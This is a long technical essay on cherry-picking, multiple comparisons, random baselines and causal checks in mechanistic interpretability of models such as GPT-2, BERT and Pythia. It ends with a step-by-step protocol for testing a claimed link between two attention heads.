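The charge of cherry-picking is partly fair. Dar and colleagues say that they chose their attention heads by hand, but not how many they examined first or how many of those had no clear pattern. Readers therefore can't tell how unusual the examples are.

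They were more careful with the MLPs, where they drew examples at random from the pairs of input and output vectors whose top 100 words overlapped by at least 15%. This is a demanding filter, since two random lists of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would share only 0.2 words on average. Roughly 4,900 of the 98,304 pairs passed it. Readers can see from the description that the examples are far from typical. For the changes caused by fine-tuning, they showed random samples. Millidge and Black, however, gave no count to support their charge, only their impression that most neurons looked like mixtures of several topics.

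Millidge and Black's claim to have avoided cherry-picking holds for the MLPs. Their counts, including the 70–80% figure, cover every MLP layer, so they don't depend on which layers looked good. The two also argue that there is no obvious way to cherry-pick when a model has only 24 MLPs. This is less convincing, because each MLP's input matrix has 1,024 singular vectors and the post shows only a few.

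The claim does not hold for the OV matrices, which supplied the most memorable examples. The five heads that Millidge and Black discuss in detail all come from layer 22, in the part of the model where they found singular vectors easiest to interpret. They included one disappointing head and published a notebook for exploring the rest, but they never counted how many OV directions had a theme. They estimated that labelling 50 directions in every head would take about 100 hours. At the speed they had already achieved, they could have labelled a random sample of 200 in about an hour and a quarter and estimated the share with a theme to within about seven percentage points. Without such a sample, their OV examples have the same weakness as the heads that Dar and colleagues chose by hand.

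### How many directions would pass by chance

With 64 dimensions in each of its 384 heads, GPT-2 medium has 24,576 OV singular directions. Suppose that none of them means anything, and that a judge sees a theme in 5% of meaningless word lists. The judge would still pass

$$0.05 \times 24{,}576 \approx 1{,}230$$

directions, far more than any paper could show. If a direction counts as interpretable when the word list for either sign passes, the number rises to about 2,400.

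A run of successes in one head is harder to explain this way. In head 10 of layer 22, Millidge and Black found themes in the second to seventh singular vectors. If a judge passed 5% of meaningless lists, the chance of six passes in a row would be $0.05^6$, and we would expect only 0.000006 such heads among the 384. If the judge passed half of them, we would expect six such heads. But Millidge and Black saw no themes in random matrices, which suggests they were not that lenient. The six vectors in head 10 also share a broad subject, writing and media, which makes luck even less likely. So the example probably reflects something in the model, but we can infer little from it about the other 383 heads.

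The same problem affects links between layers, where the number of candidates is much larger. In GPT-2 small, a layer's 12 heads have 768 write directions, and the heads in the next layer have 768 directions that their queries read. This makes $768^2 = 589{,}824$ pairs. If we treat the pairs as independent random directions in 768 dimensions, their cosines have an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. The best match, $c$, is roughly the value that we expect one pair to exceed in absolute size:

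$$589{,}824 \times P\left(|Z| > c\sqrt{768}\right) = 1$$

where $Z$ follows a standard bell curve. The solution is $c\sqrt{768} \approx 4.8$, so $c \approx 0.17$. Someone who searched all the pairs would therefore find a match nearly five standard deviations from zero in pure noise. A search over all 66 pairs of layers would reach about 0.20.

Real directions are neither random nor independent. If they are crowded into part of the space, chance matches will be closer. With 200 effective dimensions instead of 768, the best chance match between two adjacent layers would have a cosine of about 0.33. A cosine of 0.17 is therefore better treated as a lower bound on the best chance match than as a safe threshold.

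The number of candidates also affects how to read the results of Merullo and colleagues. One component of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average, and they examined only four known heads with 64 components each, or 256 in total. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of 256 would typically be about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. Their search for unknown connections to the mover head was more likely to produce a high score by chance, because the nine earlier layers contain 6,912 components. They found head 8.3, but its effect on the mover head was slight and inconsistent when they tested it.

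Statisticians have standard ways to correct for large searches. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies one called knockoffs to sparse autoencoder features. The method gives each feature an artificial copy that has the same statistical relations to the other features but no link of its own to the task. A feature counts as a discovery only if its link to the task is clearly stronger than its copy's. The paper describes its 129 discoveries as containing at most 10% false positives, but the guarantee applies to the average over repeated analyses, so this particular list could contain more. A reader still learns much more from a list with an error rate than from a few good examples.

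### The examples shown

Researchers often interpret a direction by reading the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that these texts can suggest different meanings depending on which dataset they come from. Their main example is neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a document or a business card. A researcher who used only one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron a label that the other two contradicted.

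To find out how common this was, they embedded 624,712 sentences from four datasets. They showed annotators the top ten sentences for random neurons and random directions, as well as sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set without knowing whether the sentences were random. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
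|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions did as well as neurons at producing clear patterns in their top sentences, so such a pattern is no evidence that a direction is special to the model. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

The last row also shows how easily people see patterns. Counting both agreements and disagreements, a single annotator would have found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. If a third of meaningless word lists passed in GPT-2 medium, the expected number of heads with six themes in a row would be about 0.5 instead of 0.000006. The comparison is rough because Millidge and Black required most of a list to fit its theme.

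Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction may come from one cluster and resemble one another. In support of this, they found that the top sentences for directions with a clear pattern were closer to being nearest neighbours than those for directions without one. Third, some annotators see patterns more readily than others, averaging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

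In the Quora data, the most isolated 1% of sentences also took up 48% of the top-ten places in the rankings, but the illusion persisted after the researchers removed those sentences. Feature 109 in GPT2-small, which seems to respond most strongly to names beginning with H, looks like a similar case.

Some directions in BERT do have a consistent relation to certain words, but it is hard to see in the top ten sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of word–neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, compared with far less than one in a million expected by chance.

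### Tuning parameters and the basis

A researcher can also adjust a method until its output becomes readable. Dar and colleagues needed a matrix that undoes the embedding to turn weights into tables of words. The pseudo-inverse does this exactly, but its highest-scoring words represent the original vector poorly, so they used the transpose of the embedding matrix instead. They measured this loss and had a good reason for their choice. They also normalised activations before projecting them, and subtracted the average embedding when searching for vectors on a given topic. They gave improved interpretability as the reason for both steps. Readable results are weaker evidence that a method is right when readability guided the choice of method.

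Millidge and Black had more trouble with their automated labels. They found that GPT-3 was very sensitive to the examples in its prompt. It gave themes to meaningless lists when too many of the example lists had a theme, and labeled every list meaningless when too few did. Adding a single example could make its answers much worse. They compared prompts mainly by checking the answers on lists they already knew. An equally reasonable prompt could therefore have produced a noticeably different share of interpretable directions, and the post does not show how large the difference might be.

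Cherry-picking can also affect the choice of basis. Millidge and Black prefer singular vectors to neurons partly because the singular vectors' word lists are easier to read, but in BERT even random directions gave readable results. Comparisons between bases can also be uneven, because researchers usually spend more effort on their own method than on the baselines. Liu and Han, for example, criticize the off-the-shelf ICA baseline in Cunningham and colleagues' experiments.

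### Casper's critique of circuit research

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, criticised circuit research for building stories around selected examples. Two of his main targets were papers on image networks by Chris Olah and colleagues. The 2017 paper presents feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates a neuron. Its opening images are easy to describe. Casper compared them with images he considers typical, taken from a deep layer of another network, which are much harder to make sense of. The 2020 paper explains several small circuits of neurons and the weights between them. Casper considers these explanations good hypotheses, but he objects that the researchers picked a few circuits from an enormous number of possible ones without correcting for testing many hypotheses.

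Casper also questioned how the 2017 paper checked its interpretations. The paper supported its account of one neuron with real images that activate it. Casper asked why researchers shouldn't simply use the real images, since in other researchers' tests these had helped people predict a network's responses better than generated images did. A commenter replied that generated images can show which aspect of similar-looking photographs a neuron responds to. Casper accepted that the two are useful together, but still wanted more rigorous tests. The reply is a good defence of feature visualisation, but it doesn't answer the complaint about selection.

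Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as finding all the names in a sentence, removing those that occur twice and returning the one that remains. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives a pair to someone, whom the model must name. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the rule returns "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie". One example can't show how often the rule fails, but it does show that the circuit explains a narrower task than the name "indirect object identification" suggests.

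Casper adds that papers on circuits seldom explain how researchers chose the task. If they tried several tasks and kept the one with the clearest circuit, they ran a search that the paper doesn't report. Casper gives no evidence that anyone did this, but readers can't rule it out from the papers. He also points to earlier work in which researchers "trained" a network only by deleting weights. A subnetwork that performs a task may therefore be partly a product of the search that found it.

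Casper admits to putting his own best results in the first figure of a paper, and agrees that good examples help readers build intuition. He thinks exploratory work should continue, as long as researchers label it as such. He also thinks that some of the work he criticises, including a study of modular addition, leaves little room for doubt about how the networks operate. His critique is strongest against explanations that rest mainly on selected examples, and weaker against the IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues also ablated the circuit and showed that the model did worse.

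### Several stories for one network

Even an explanation that passes a strict test may not be the only one that would. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search for alternatives systematically. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to do this with simpler logical steps, including

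$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B), \qquad (A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

The two formulas always give the same answer, but they describe different computations inside the network. When the inputs are $(0,0)$, both bracketed steps are false in either formula. When the inputs are $(1,1)$, both steps are true in the formula on the left and false in the one on the right.

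Méloux and colleagues first looked for subnetworks that compute XOR without the rest of the network. They found 85 with perfect accuracy. For each one, they listed the ways to assign every neuron a logical step consistent with its activations. There were 535.8 assignments per subnetwork on average, or about 45,500 in all.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two of the 56 formulas they had listed for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out each step. To test a placement of steps onto neurons, they replaced the value of a step with its value from another input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the two outputs agreed. They found 159 placements for which the outputs agreed every time, including some for each formula.

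Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant beyond four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

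These totals may exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm, which may be a minor difference. Also, a subnetwork that can compute XOR on its own may not be the part the full network uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter tests, which require a reason for leaving each component out, could rule out some explanations. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

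They also discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, an explanation of a network can be good enough for some purposes if it predicts what the network will do. But when a paper claims to have found the algorithm that a network uses, passing a test that a rival algorithm also passes is not enough. If both pass, the choice between them depends on which one the researchers thought of first or found easier to describe.

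Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks with no attention heads, so their counts don't apply to language models. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Selection that nobody intends

Most selection is probably not meant to mislead. A researcher who gets an unreadable word list may look for a bug, try another head or change the projection, but is more likely to write up a readable list. Errors that look right can therefore survive longer. The bug in Elhage and colleagues' composition scores may be an example, because the faulty diagram clearly showed a link that made sense. Millidge and Black's post originally contained the same picture for two different heads, and a commenter caught the mistake.

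Statisticians have begun to treat this as a statistical problem. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) warns that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples, and calls for methods that account for screening thousands of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), from the same group as the XOR study, argues that a discovered circuit is an estimate that can be unstable, so a single result can make people too confident.

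Even a researcher who runs only one analysis and reports it in full may have determined the result by choosing that analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured how much such choices matter for IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and combined different search methods, ways of ablating components, evaluation metrics, size thresholds, prompts and seeds, all taken from published code. This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how many components it involves.

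Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of results) was that many components, mostly in early layers, were responsible for the behaviour. The next most common (28.5%) was that a few components, mostly in late layers, were responsible. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Using the same evaluation metric throughout reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, while using the same seed made almost no difference.

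The 73.2% figure overstates the problem because it includes disagreements about circuit size, which depends partly on the threshold the analyst sets. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by whether they lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The searches therefore find something about the model, but an analyst who makes different reasonable choices still has more than a one-in-four chance of placing the behaviour in a different group of layers.

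Other researchers have found circuits with different structures that perform the same computation, so these circuits could be different descriptions of the same mechanism. Mahale tested this by comparing how the circuits function and found almost no agreement beyond chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). The circuits are therefore unlikely to be interchangeable, at least for the one model and task Mahale studied.

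## Checks that expose a selected explanation

Readers usually can't find out how many heads or directions a researcher looked at before choosing what to publish, but they can still test the published explanation. It should do better than the same analysis applied to noise, and it should hold for directions that nobody picked. It should also predict what the model does on new text and what happens when someone changes the weights. These checks catch different mistakes, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

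### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods that were standard at the time. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scan measures many points in the brain, and if researchers test every point without correcting for the number of tests, some will pass by chance.

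Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, got a similar result from a BERT model with random weights. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and found several principal components that correlated, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether the review was positive. Luck could explain this, since 300 sentences give up to 299 components per layer, and about 15 of those should pass by chance.

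They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, and it predicted the sentiment better than guessing. This result is less likely to be luck, because a random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so the activations still depend on whether the review contains words like "awful". Correcting for multiple tests would not remove this correlation, because it is real. Comparing the trained network with random ones guards against wrongly concluding that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

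Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a test. They apply the method to the trained network to get a score $T$, then to $B$ randomised networks to get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

The test used 20 randomised networks. In probes for sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. In probes for parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. In probes of Pythia-160m for the location of places, the final layers passed clearly, scoring about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline.

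With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, so a researcher can test only one layer before needing a correction. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so testing all 384 heads of GPT-2 medium would take at least 7,679 random networks.

The randomisation also has to suit the method. Besides randomising the weights, Méloux and colleagues suggest shuffling the labels or applying a random rotation to the activations. A random rotation doesn't help test a linear probe, because the probe can undo it and get the same score.

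### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three untrained versions of each. For two of these, they replaced the weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance; one version also replaced the token embeddings, and the other kept the trained ones. The third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding for a token each time it appeared.

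One study trained autoencoders on the residual streams of trained and untrained versions of a transformer and drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated it. In many settings, latents from untrained models scored about as well as latents from trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. A high average score therefore shows that the latents follow patterns someone can describe, but not that the model learned them.

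One possible reason is that language is already sparse. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve enough of this structure for an autoencoder to recover it. In support of this, latents from untrained models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, regardless of layer. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. The range of tokens therefore distinguished trained models from untrained ones, which the interpretability scores did not.

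The result has exceptions. Untrained models scored relatively poorly at the smallest sizes, and earlier studies of one-layer transformers and of chess models had found clear differences between trained and random networks. So a researcher has to run the baseline rather than assume its score will be high or low.

Another check keeps the trained model and randomises the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. Replacing a model's activations with reconstructions from these autoencoders damaged its predictions only modestly more than using reconstructions from fully trained ones. When classifiers used the five best latents, the gap between the frozen and fully trained autoencoders was 3–8%. A version that allowed only small adjustments to the random decoder matched and sometimes beat the fully trained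 autoencoders. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the decoder's directions are the model's features.

### Random baselines for word lists

A researcher who finds themes in the word lists of a head's singular vectors can compare them with lists from noise, most easily from random directions in the residual stream. Random Gaussian weights give the same comparison if the researcher keeps the trained unembedding, because the singular vectors of a Gaussian matrix point in uniformly random directions. If the unembedding is random too, related words no longer have related vectors, so a list could have a theme only by luck.

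A stricter comparison is with random mixtures of the head's own write directions:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{64} a_k u_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{64} a_k^2 = 1$$

If everything a head writes concerns places, its singular vectors will produce lists of places and easily beat random residual directions. But so will any mixture of the singular vectors, so the lists are evidence about the head's output as a whole and not about the SVD's axes. The singular vectors beat the mixtures only if each vector has its own theme, such as rain, dogs or killing. A typical mixture contains each of the 64 directions at about an eighth of its full strength, so its word list should then be a jumble.

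Millidge and Black's examples from GPT-2 medium include both kinds of head. Most of the vectors in head 10 of layer 22 concern writing and media, so that head might do little better than mixtures of its own vectors. Head 3 should do much better than its mixtures because its vectors have unrelated themes.

For an MLP's input matrix, equally weighted mixtures of the read directions are no stricter a check than random directions, because the 1,024 read directions span the whole residual stream of GPT-2 medium. Weighting each direction by its singular value makes the check stricter, and multiplying a random vector by the transposed matrix does this. The resulting mixtures favour the directions the matrix responds to most strongly, but don't depend on the SVD's axes.

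Millidge and Black ran only the easy comparison, with Gaussian matrices, and gave no pass rate. Franco and colleagues came closer to the strict comparison by randomly rotating the singular vectors of attention heads, but they tested attention scores, not word lists. Staats and colleagues compared singular values with those of random matrices. This can show that training shaped a direction, but not what the direction means.

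A direction can also beat every random baseline just because the weights reflect which words tend to occur together. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, finds directions with readable themes without using a network. It takes the SVD of a table that counts how often each word occurs in each document. A themed word list from a transformer's weights may therefore show only this kind of co-occurrence.

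### Reporting every direction, or a random sample

Random baselines work only if the judge is equally strict with real and random lists. The safest way to ensure this is to mix the two and hide which is which, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with sentences from BERT. Researchers also need to judge every direction or a random sample of them. If 10% of directions had no theme, a random sample of 30 would contain only themed ones about 4% of the time, so finding themes in all 30 would be good evidence that most directions have them. Finding themes in 30 hand-picked directions would be no evidence of this. Selection also matters for training runs, because leaving out one seed can reverse a comparison.

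Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, applied this approach to single weights. Training a weight-sparse transformer forces nearly all its weights to zero, in the hope that the few that remain have clear functions. They studied two such models, one that predicts Python code, with about 99% of its weights at zero, and one that predicts simple stories, with about 98%. For comparison, they used Pythia-70m and a dense model with the same architecture as the story model. They drew non-zero weights at random from the MLP layers of each model.

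For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote 100 short Python functions, each a guess at where the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To score a function $f$, they measured the model's loss when the weight was present everywhere ($L_0$), nowhere ($L_\varnothing$), only where $f$ is true ($L_f$), and only where $f$ is false ($L_{\neg f}$). The share of the damage that each partial restoration repairs is

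$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

and the score is the smaller of recovery and $1 - \text{inverse}$. A perfect function has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A function that is always true would also score 1, so they rejected any that were true at more than half of the positions. The best remaining function had to reach 0.75.

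A function that is true at a random fraction $p$ of positions scores about $p$ on average, so chance should give at most 0.5. But on a single text, chance can produce a much higher score. If a weight's whole effect comes from one token, a function that is true at a random half of the positions has an even chance of scoring 1, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim kept the best of 100 functions. They therefore retested the winning function on text not used to choose it. The strictest version of this test used ten separate texts and required the average score to be clearly above chance.

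| Share of non-zero weights that pass | Original text | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model, code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models did better on every measure, and the gap relative to the dense models widened as the test became stricter. The headline figure depends heavily on which column is used. The study's earlier ICML abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the test on one new text. The July 2026 preprint changed "are" to "appear" in the title, but its abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns.

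Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but this is true only because they count the parameters that are zero. At least 85% of the weights that have any effect failed the strictest test. The rates also changed by up to 30 percentage points when they used a different language model to write the functions, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

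A failure can also reflect the kind of explanation the method allows. One weight in the code model helps keep the model from closing a quotation too early. The best function for explaining this weight scored −0.98 when functions could use only the current token, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The score was 0.83 when functions could look back eight tokens.

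Even a study with these safeguards can choose evidence to fit a story. In an appendix, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examine a neuron that responds to verbs of speech. They sort the 20 strongest of its 86 non-zero input weights into five roles. One role, suppressing words such as "would", rests on a single weight with a score of 0.27. They acknowledge that this weight fails the test but keep it because it fits the roles of the other weights.

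Reporting every result removes the effect of choosing examples, but the labels are still incomplete because the functions in this study predict when a weight matters, not what it does. The same scoring could work for singular directions if one removed a rank-one part of a matrix instead of a single weight and used random directions from the same matrix as the baseline.

### Predicting what happens on new inputs

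Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim drew their new texts from the same source as the original. A harder test uses inputs of a different kind. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* on a common way of explaining attention heads, which keeps a few leading singular vectors and ignores the rest. They took the SVD of the head's keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences, so their singular vectors come from activations, not weights.

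Friedman and colleagues began with two-layer transformers that learned to close nested brackets, using 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. In the second layer, each key and query has 32 dimensions. When they kept only four, the simplified model still made the same prediction as the full model nearly 100% of the time on new sentences whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the full model was almost always right, but the simplified one often gave a different answer. Someone who had tested the four-dimensional explanation only on familiar patterns would have thought it nearly perfect.

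The leading directions seem to capture coarse properties, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. On unfamiliar patterns, the simplified head often attended to a bracket an even number of positions too early. The full model must use smaller directions to find the exact depth.

The full model was about 75% accurate on nesting deeper than ten levels. An eight-dimensional version did badly at depths 11 and 12, including in cases that the full model got right. Another simplification, which puts all the attention on the highest-scoring token, matched the full model well on every other test but did slightly better than it on deep nesting. So a simplified model can make the original look less or more capable than it is.

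Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD experiment on four-layer transformers that they trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one head at a time and found that the simplified and original models agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The difference was statistically significant across three training runs. They found no such gap for Java code with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

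The largest gap came from one head when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Keeping 16 of the head's 64 dimensions reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. The head appears to be an induction head, one of the best-known mechanisms in the field, but those 16 dimensions were not enough to describe it.

The SVD of a weight matrix avoids part of this problem, but researchers often use prompts to decide which singular vectors matter, as Ahmad and colleagues did. Researchers could test such a selection on prompts with different wording or a different subject. Correct predictions on those prompts still wouldn't guarantee the right mechanism, as the two formulas for XOR showed.

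### Changing the model

Ablation and editing test whether the model uses a direction. These tests supported the "fire" and "ice" labels in GPT-2 medium, but the size of an effect is harder to interpret.

Redundancy can hide a real effect. Suppose a later head attends to a name whenever it receives a signal of at least 1, and two earlier heads each write a signal of 1. Removing either earlier head changes nothing because the other still supplies enough signal, but removing both stops the later head from attending to the name. A researcher who tests one head at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Méloux and colleagues cite a study that found this in language models and named it the "hydra effect". To detect the hidden effect, researchers can find the components that write the same signal and remove them together.

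Setting a direction's strength to zero can make the information it carries look more important than it is, because zero may put the model in a state that it never normally reaches. Suppose the strength always lies between 4 and 6. The predictions may get worse at zero because the model relies on a constant offset of about 5, even if the variation between 4 and 6 has no effect on them. Setting the strength to its average, or to its value on another text, removes the information and keeps the offset.

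Copying values between prompts has its own trap. Take an activation with two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 on both prompts. A researcher who tests the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ copies its value from prompt B to prompt A:

$$(1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, -1)$$

The second coordinate is now −1, which changes the model's output. The model doesn't use the information, but this change makes the diagonal look like the direction that carries it. Copying each coordinate separately would have revealed this, because neither copy changes the output. One can likewise split a singular vector into the part that a later head reads and the part it doesn't, and test each separately.

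Causal tests also need random baselines. Removing random directions of the same size shows how much damage any such change would do, and Gentile and colleagues included this control for CLIP. Running the whole procedure on an untrained network is also useful, because Méloux and colleagues cite a proof that one family of causal methods can produce explanations even for random networks.

### Testing one link between two heads

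Suppose a search through the weights of GPT-2 small suggests that component 12 of head 5.3 feeds the queries of head 8.1. This example is made up, but a researcher could test a real link as follows.

1. Write down the claim and what would refute it. For example: "While a quotation is open, head 5.3 writes along direction $u$, and this makes head 8.1 attend to the opening quotation mark. Removing the signal should lower that attention by at least a tenth." Record the size of the search as well. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. With 64 components in the earlier head and three kinds of input to the later one, a full search covers 1,824,768 scores.

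2. Check that $u$ stays stable under a little noise in the weights of head 5.3. If it mixes with a neighbouring singular vector, the claim should be about the plane that the two span.

3. Compare the composition score with a strict baseline. Rotate the 64 write directions of head 5.3 at random within the space they span, and record the best of the 64 new scores. Repeat this many times. Taking the best score each time matters because the search also picked the best. If component 12 doesn't stand out, the link may belong to the head's output as a whole.

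4. Run the model on ordinary text, including passages with quotations. Check that head 5.3 writes along $u$ when head 8.1 could use it, since a strong link in the weights may be interference that does nothing useful.

5. Test the label on new text. If it came from novels, use it to predict when the signal will be strong in news reports. Have someone compare the predictions with the results without knowing which belong to $u$ and which to random directions.

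6. Change only this link. If $s$ is the strength of the signal on this text and $s'$ its strength on a text with no open quotation, replace the vector $x$ that head 8.1 uses for its query with
$$x' = x + (s' - s)\,u$$
and leave every other component unchanged. Compare the drop in attention with the effect of equally large changes along random mixtures of head 5.3's write directions. If little happens, look for other heads that write along $u$ and change their signals too.

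7. Correct for the number of pairs searched. If the composition score is the only evidence, Bonferroni's correction requires $p$ below $0.05/1{,}824{,}768$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{-8}$. On a bell curve, that is about 5.4 standard deviations above the average. Real scores may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, so it is safer to give each head's output its own random rotation, repeat the whole search, and compare the best scores. With 99 such repeats, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.01. Real directions are more crowded than rotated ones, so a link that only just passes is still doubtful.

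If the researcher takes the 20 highest-scoring links to step 6, the threshold for each causal test is $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. By the formula for $p$ above, reaching this threshold requires at least 399 random changes per link. The published result should report all 20 links, including those that failed.
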